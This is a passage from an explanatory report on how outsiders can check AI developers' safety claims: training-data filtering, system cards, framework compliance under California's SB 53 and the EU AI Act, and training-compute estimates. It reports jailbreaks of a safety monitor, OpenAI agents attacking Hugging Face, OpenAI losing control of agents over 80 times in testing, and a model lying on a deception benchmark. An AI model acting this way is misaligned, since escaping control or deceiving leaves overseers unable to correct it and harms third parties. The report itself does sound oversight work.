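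Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well attacks can tell whether a text was in a model's training data in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using 128 reference models per attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models that made a single pass through the amount of text considered optimal for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest, with about a billion parameters. Changing the random order of the training data could also flip many of the verdicts on individual texts. Repeating this test on a frontier model would mean training scores of similar models, which no outsider can afford.

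Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. For one model, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not been in its training set. Half of the texts in that experiment were training texts, whereas a good filter should leave very few hazardous texts in the training set. If only 1% of the texts tested had been training texts, a verdict based on equally strong evidence would have been right about 2% of the time.

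Methods that don't need reference models take less compute. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.59 for several standard methods of this kind. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts, they caught only 15% to 18% of the training texts.

At those rates, a test of 1,000 hazardous papers might still expose a developer that had not filtered at all. The test would flag about 100 papers if the developer had removed them all and at least 150 if it had removed none, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But if the developer had removed 95% of the papers, the test would flag about 103 on average, which nobody could distinguish from 100.

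The comparison also requires an accurate estimate of how often the test wrongly flags similar papers that the model has never seen. Papers published after training ended are unseen, but Hayes and colleagues warn that newer texts differ in other ways, which has inflated earlier results. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that existing methods often mistake unseen texts for training texts.

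Getting the model to recite a hazardous paper word for word would be much better evidence that the filter missed the paper, but failing to do so would show little. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of their 713 correctly identified texts would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

### Whether the model lacks the knowledge

A model could learn hazardous facts from other sources even if its developer removed every hazardous paper from the training data, so its knowledge needs a separate test. The usual test is WMDP, a public set of four-option questions on subjects related to weapons. A score well above the 25% expected from guessing suggests that the model has the knowledge, but some questions can be answered correctly without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology section.

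A percentage reduction can also mislead when the model knew little before filtering. Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so the lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best public example of a filtering claim that outsiders can check, because O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models along with the data and code. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, removed only those that a small classifier also flagged.

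The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the biological questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology to bring the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer.

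Two other results help a checker work out why a model does badly. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Filtered models also did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, but circuit-broken models did not.

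### Explaining a low score

Suppose a checker asks an open-weight model 1,000 four-option questions about hazardous biology, replaces each refusal with a random guess, and gets a score of 26%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23.4% to 28.8%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may be doing no better than chance. The same score could come from a model that was never trained on the material, one that learned the answers but has a safeguard hiding them, or one too weak to answer hard questions on any subject.

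Counting the refusals is an obvious start, but a safeguard such as circuit breaking can lower the score without any. Further tests separate the explanations:

| Test | Filtered data | Hidden by a safeguard | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard questions on harmless subjects | Well above chance | Well above chance | Near chance |
| The original questions, with a passage containing the answer | Large rise | Refusals or little change | Depends on reading ability |
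| The original questions, after further training on unrelated text | Little change | Quick rise | Little change |

If the model scores 60% on the harmless questions, general weakness doesn't explain a low score on the hazardous ones. If its score on the hazardous questions then jumps from 26% to 45% after brief training on Wikipedia, the model already had the knowledge, and the claim that it didn't is false. If the score stays near 26% after that training but rises to 80% when the model is given the passages, missing knowledge is the best explanation.

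Even that result would not show that the developer ran a filter, since a dataset of mostly computer code might contain little virology anyway. Slow relearning also does not prove that the model never saw the text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

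The results from biology may not carry over to other filtering claims, such as a developer's claim to have filtered out a tendency to deceive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

For a closed model, outsiders can ask the harmless questions and supply the passages, but they usually can't retrain the model without its safeguards. If the model fails without a passage and succeeds with one, the developer may have filtered the training data, or a safeguard may be blocking requests for dangerous facts while letting the model discuss facts the user supplied.

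## Checking that evaluations were run and releases approved

Pre-release tests and approvals usually leave more of a public record than data filtering does. In February 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "completed our full testing and governance process". OpenAI had already published a description of that process and a system card for the model, so anyone could compare the two.

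The comparison has four steps:

1. List what the developer's safety framework required on the day of release, and separate firm requirements from optional ones.
2. Match each requirement to a published result, noting the date and the exact model version.
3. Compare successive versions of the framework, in case a requirement changed around the time of the release.
4. Look for contradictions from outside testers, staff, court papers or securities filings.

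OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex. Staff must test a model in three areas and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. If the model reaches "High" capability in an area, the group also reviews its safeguards. Senior management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Some items are optional. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and a tester is available, so a missing outside test would not break the promise.

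The results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reports in the card | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Results in all three areas | OpenAI reported the tests |
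| Safeguards against misuse before public release | A description and test results, some from older models | Reported, but partly for other models |
| Strong security controls | A general description that refers to the weights of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product | No test result to match |
| Safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's wishes) for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI calls inadequate for a formal safeguards report | Apparently not met, but disputed |
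| Review by the Safety Advisory Group | The group found the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient | Approval reported, without a date or any dissent |

The second row includes tests of the monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it, but it was attached to older models, the latest of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". That is plausible because the monitor is a separate program, but OpenAI reports no test of this claim.

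Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar problem at Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but outsiders could not confirm this.

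### What a system card proves

A system card proves that the developer reported a result, but not that it ran the test well or reported every test. OpenAI states that the GPT-5.3-Codex card includes only "a subset" of its tests for disallowed content, and that technical problems limited testing to 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark. Readers can allow for omissions that a developer discloses, but they can't tell how many it doesn't disclose.

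Outsiders can check whether a system card is consistent with itself. In one card, OpenAI tested its models on 15 simulated network attacks and wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve one called Leaked Token. In the results table, that model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The overall pass rates support the table, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is listed at 60% (9 of 15) and GPT-5.2-Codex at 53% (8 of 15). The table also lists GPT-5.2 Thinking at 47% (7 of 15) but shows no result for four of the attacks. Its pass rate on the other 11 was 64%. These discrepancies don't affect the safety decision, but a reader can find them in a few minutes using only the card.

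Approvals are harder to assess. OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks of the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six were "not blocking", and the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. These decisions may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had other safeguards, such as suspending accounts. But OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks, or how severe, would have stopped the release. An outsider can therefore confirm that the company reported an approval, but not that it could have decided against release.

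A record of refused approvals would help outsiders check claims about release approvals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to an internal model after staff saw new kinds of failure. The pause followed problems in use, not a failed pre-release review, and the existing pre-deployment tests had missed those failures. Even complete and accurate test results can therefore omit the failures that matter most.

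### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, based its allegation on the fourth row of the table. It said that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and so may have broken SB 53. This California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

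OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". It believes the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

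The dispute is over how to read one row of a table in the framework. The column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only where the risk it addresses exists. However, The Midas Project's reading is stronger, because the framework elsewhere lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI should have presented low autonomy as evidence in a safeguards report, instead of using it as a reason not to produce one.

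Even under OpenAI's interpretation, outsiders can't settle whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust test for this capability. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI's position. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce novel results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

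The spokesperson's claim is therefore refuted if the framework is read as its safeguards column is worded, and not checkable with public access if it is read as OpenAI says it intended. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticised OpenAI for not updating the framework before the release. An update would have avoided most of the dispute. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

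Some disputed promises are more specific. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The numerical limit made the conflict obvious, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

### Comparing versions and scoring written promises

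Automated services can help a checker track changes to a framework, although many of the changes they find are trivial. For example, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to one of OpenAI's framework pages on 21 July that replaced one blog post link with another. Substantive changes do not always weaken a framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison from April 2025, credits the new version with fixing a confused approach to misuse but also calls for stronger security commitments.

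The most important change may be the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May 2026, nearly four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex release. Its middle tier for cybersecurity closely matches the High threshold in the older framework, but it lists no required safeguards for that tier. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" ones. The Midas Project could hardly have made the same allegation under this wording. OpenAI says the older framework still guides its practice, so a checker now has to say which of the two a release may have breached. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also wrote a separate and thinner framework for SB 53.

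*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

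Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing promises that at least one competitor had already made. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

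These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not whether they keep those promises. The researchers work at SaferAI, which also helped write the standard they scored against, and another group might weight the criteria differently. Several of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. The most useful finding for someone checking a release is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. A checker who finds one of these phrases in the first step should mark the item as impossible to breach.

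### Reviewing a test without rerunning it

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold for High capability. METR (2025) reviewed the method.

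METR's reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of an older model, o4-mini, that had gone through the same kind of training. They then questioned OpenAI's researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the scope to changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

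The review led to changes. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered especially because it was the only one of four on which OpenAI's o3 model had not beaten human experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test. Someone who read only the final results would have been unlikely to spot either weakness.

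METR learned less about what result would have counted as High. OpenAI first said that it makes a "holistic" judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that developers show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests, which would let others check whether a company had changed them afterwards.

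METR did not rerun the experiments or judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It can vouch for parts of the method, but not for the scores. Its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval of the published review, and METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Staff, lawsuits and securities filings

Employees can reveal things that no published document contains, such as a skipped test or an objection that management overruled. An account from a named employee who attended the approval meeting and kept the minutes is strong evidence. Checkers can use an anonymous remark about rushed testing mainly to decide what to ask for next.

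Court papers need similar care, because a complaint proves only that someone made an accusation. In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If such warnings come out in court, with dates and recipients, they would be far better evidence of how OpenAI approved the release than anything in a system card.

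California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission deserves more weight than the other claims because OpenAI would know the number and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but the public has only the state's account of it. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may not settle whether breaking a published framework violates SB 53.

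Securities filings are most useful for comparing wording. Suppose a developer says on its blog that it evaluates every model before release, but warns investors in a filing that it may release some models before finishing its evaluations. The filing shows that the company was unwilling to make the broader claim where a misleading statement could bring legal liability, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped a test. A checker should ask which releases the warning refers to.

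### What the law makes visible

Three laws now require developers to document some of this work, though much of the detail goes only to the authorities.

| Law | What the public sees | What only the authorities see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The safety framework, major changes to it with reasons, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
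| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The full framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

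SB 53 requires a framework from developers that exceed a training-compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under its legal framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its EU reports on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception could apply often because OpenAI frequently releases more capable models.

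SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. OpenAI could rely on this exemption in the GPT-5.3-Codex case if it believed that its framework was ambiguous. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, but that rule does not cover a blog post aimed at the public.

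Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators removed the attorney general's power to issue rules from the final bill, so the attorney general can't clarify this that way. Court rulings or a new law will probably have to settle the question.

Whistleblowers protected by SB 53 may reveal more than the reports the law requires. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer from another team who noticed a skipped evaluation might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports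 without identifying details, so the public may learn that staff raised concerns but not which release they were about. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

*Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says the reasoning behind SB 53 is that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify the claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and needs stronger capacity for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Gallagher is more critical and argues that the law leaves verification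 to the companies.

In California's investigation of OpenAI, the attorney general could issue subpoenas, which no journalist or academic can do. But according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that account is accurate, even a state authority may need a court order to get the records that would show whether a company followed its own process.

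## Estimating training compute from outside

Whether California's SB 53 or the stricter part of the EU's AI Act applies to a model depends largely on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. A developer that says its model is below a threshold is making a process claim about its training run. Training logs would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them, so they have to estimate training compute from other facts.

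The estimate doesn't need to be precise. If a model is twenty times over the threshold, a threefold error makes no difference.

### The current thresholds and what counts towards them

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and should estimate the total compute before a large run starts. The developer can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

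The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act in May. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on governing models after training, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

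Under California's frontier AI law, a model's total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law covers developers who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a developer may be covered before the run ends.

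The EU guidelines are more detailed:

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's weights | Evaluations and other diagnostic tests |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model), including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into this one |
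| | Training reward models, which score the main model's answers |
| | Experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something |

If a company fine-tunes its own model, even after release, the Commission adds the fine-tuning compute to that model's total. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that company can't determine or estimate the original compute, and the model already counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

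Developers calculate their training compute totals themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to verify these totals or confirm that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. An outside estimate may therefore be the only check on a developer's figure.

### Two formulas, tested on Llama 3.1 405B

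The first formula uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

The second formula uses the hardware:

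training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta disclosed the inputs to both formulas in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at about 40% utilisation. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers.

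- From the model and data: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- From the hardware: (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is about 16% higher. The two would match if utilisation had averaged 34.5%, which could happen if the total hours included time lost to interruptions. The difference is within the 30% error that the Commission allows developers in their own estimates, and both results are clearly above the EU threshold and below California's.

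Anyone can count the parameters in the weights Meta released, but the token count and GPU hours are Meta's own figures. The two figures imply similar amounts of compute, which is reassuring because a developer that understated one would have to adjust the other to match, but this is not independent confirmation.

The one-third limit for modifications is also high. In this example, another company would have to fine-tune all of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters on about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present.

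Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The first formula should count only these active parameters, and including the rest is a common mistake. DeepSeek-V2, for example, has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure used by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maintains a large database of AI models. Using all 236 billion would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

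The second formula is error-prone because a chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision, so the same chip hours could represent about twice as much compute.

### Inferring the inputs for a closed model

Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these inputs, so outsiders have to infer them:

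| Clue | What it helps estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the model's output | Active parameters | The provider may use more chips or generate several tokens at once |
| Price per token | Active parameters | The profit margin is unknown |
| EU summary of training content | Training tokens | Gives only very broad ranges |
| Benchmark scores | Total training compute | Better training methods and longer reasoning also raise scores |
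| Statements about training cost | Chip hours | The hourly price and what the cost includes are unknown |
| Chip purchases or site power | The most compute a developer could have used | Chips do other work, and developers also rent them |

Output speed can set an upper limit on how many active parameters a model has. To write one token for one user, a server normally reads each active parameter from memory once. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If it produces 100 tokens per second for that user and stores each parameter in one byte, the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. But the limit would double if the provider used twice as many chips, and users can't see how many it uses.

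A public data summary can set a lower limit on the number of training tokens. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Assuming OpenAI trained the model on all of them, the model crossed the EU threshold if it has more than about 167 billion active parameters, and California's if it has more than about 1.7 trillion. The checker would still need evidence of the model's size.

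Errors in the inputs multiply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Suppose this means $30 million to $60 million, and the checker chooses plausible ranges for everything else:

| Input | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $30 million | $60 million |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $4 | $2 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 1,978 |
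| Utilisation | 30% | 45% |
| Training compute | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

No single input varies by more than a factor of two, but the highest compute estimate is 12 times the lowest. The lowest is below the EU threshold, and the highest is just below California's.

The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, though. If they are independent, and each range is about equally likely to contain the true value, the combined range spans a factor of about 3.6 (*e* raised to √(3(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)). That gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Independence is an assumption, and a checker who relies on it should say so. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within both ranges.

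Chip counts are better for calculating what a developer could have done. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same chips would pass the EU threshold in less than three days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same utilisation, a training run there could pass California's threshold in a little over four days. This doesn't show that any run did, because a data centre can also serve customers or run thousands of small experiments.

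The calculation can sometimes rule out a large run. A developer with only 1,000 H100s, running continuously at their 16-bit peak for 90 days, would perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. However, the checker would have to know that the developer used no other chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses differs from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies.

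Company accounts have a similar problem, because they report spending by period instead of by model. Epoch AI compared the research spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with their training runs by matching each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. The one-quarter lag is a sensible assumption, but it could assign the cost of one model to another.

### Epoch AI's estimates and how accurate they are

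By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. To find candidates, it looked at recent releases from developers with enough hardware, top scorers on benchmarks, and popular large models on Hugging Face. It prefers to calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, or from hardware and training time. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument that the model probably crossed the threshold.

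When a developer disclosed too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimated it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute and found the compute that matched the developer's model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks.

The best test of such an estimate would be a later disclosure by the developer. Epoch AI used a substitute. It removed models with known compute from the data one at a time, estimated them from the rest, and compared the results:

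| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the method made the same mistake with a model trained on 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimating 2.0 × 10²⁵. Both models were just below the threshold, where accuracy matters most.

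Inflection, another developer, said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which allows a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for the model's weaker predecessor, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least that much. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, about 20% more than Epoch AI's estimate. This isn't strong evidence, because Inflection may have been guessing about GPT-4 too.

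The benchmark method is much less useful for current models. Epoch AI did not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also rise when they compute for longer before answering. It also avoided the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because newer training methods get better scores from the same compute, and those higher scores would have made the estimate too high. Both problems apply to nearly every leading model of 2026.

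Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept that pace after Grok 4, they would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Developers have probably done larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the compute used.

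However, a trend is not enough to estimate an individual model's training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, which it lists at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. If that prediction was right, GPT-6 is above the EU threshold, but it could still be above or below California's.

Outside sources also disagree about which models have crossed the California threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An article on SB 53 by Brookings, a US think tank, said that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above them. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶, and rates the estimate as high-precision. It based the estimate on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Those statements could be exaggerated, but the estimate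 would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold. Even without Grok-3, "several orders of magnitude" was wrong, because Llama 3.1 405B had come within a factor of three in 2024. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

An outsider who knows a model's exact size and number of training tokens can still get the legal total wrong, because the first formula leaves out some of the computation that counts toward that total.

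In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes about six. California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward training compute. The EU guidelines don't name it, but they count any computation that directly updates the weights and, as a general rule, any that contributes to the model's abilities. Failed attempts probably count too, since the guidelines include discarded synthetic samples.

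Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, and its developer uses a model of the same size to write synthetic data:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × (15 × 10¹²) | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 10 trillion private synthetic tokens, of which the developer keeps 1 trillion for training | 2 × 10¹¹ × (10 × 10¹²) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: writing 2 trillion tokens and training on 0.5 trillion | 2 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) + 6 × 10¹¹ × (0.5 × 10¹²) | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
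| Total | | 11.7 × 10²⁴ |

An outsider who used only the first row would put the model below the EU threshold, but the full total is 17% above it. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the second row would not count and the total would fall to 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

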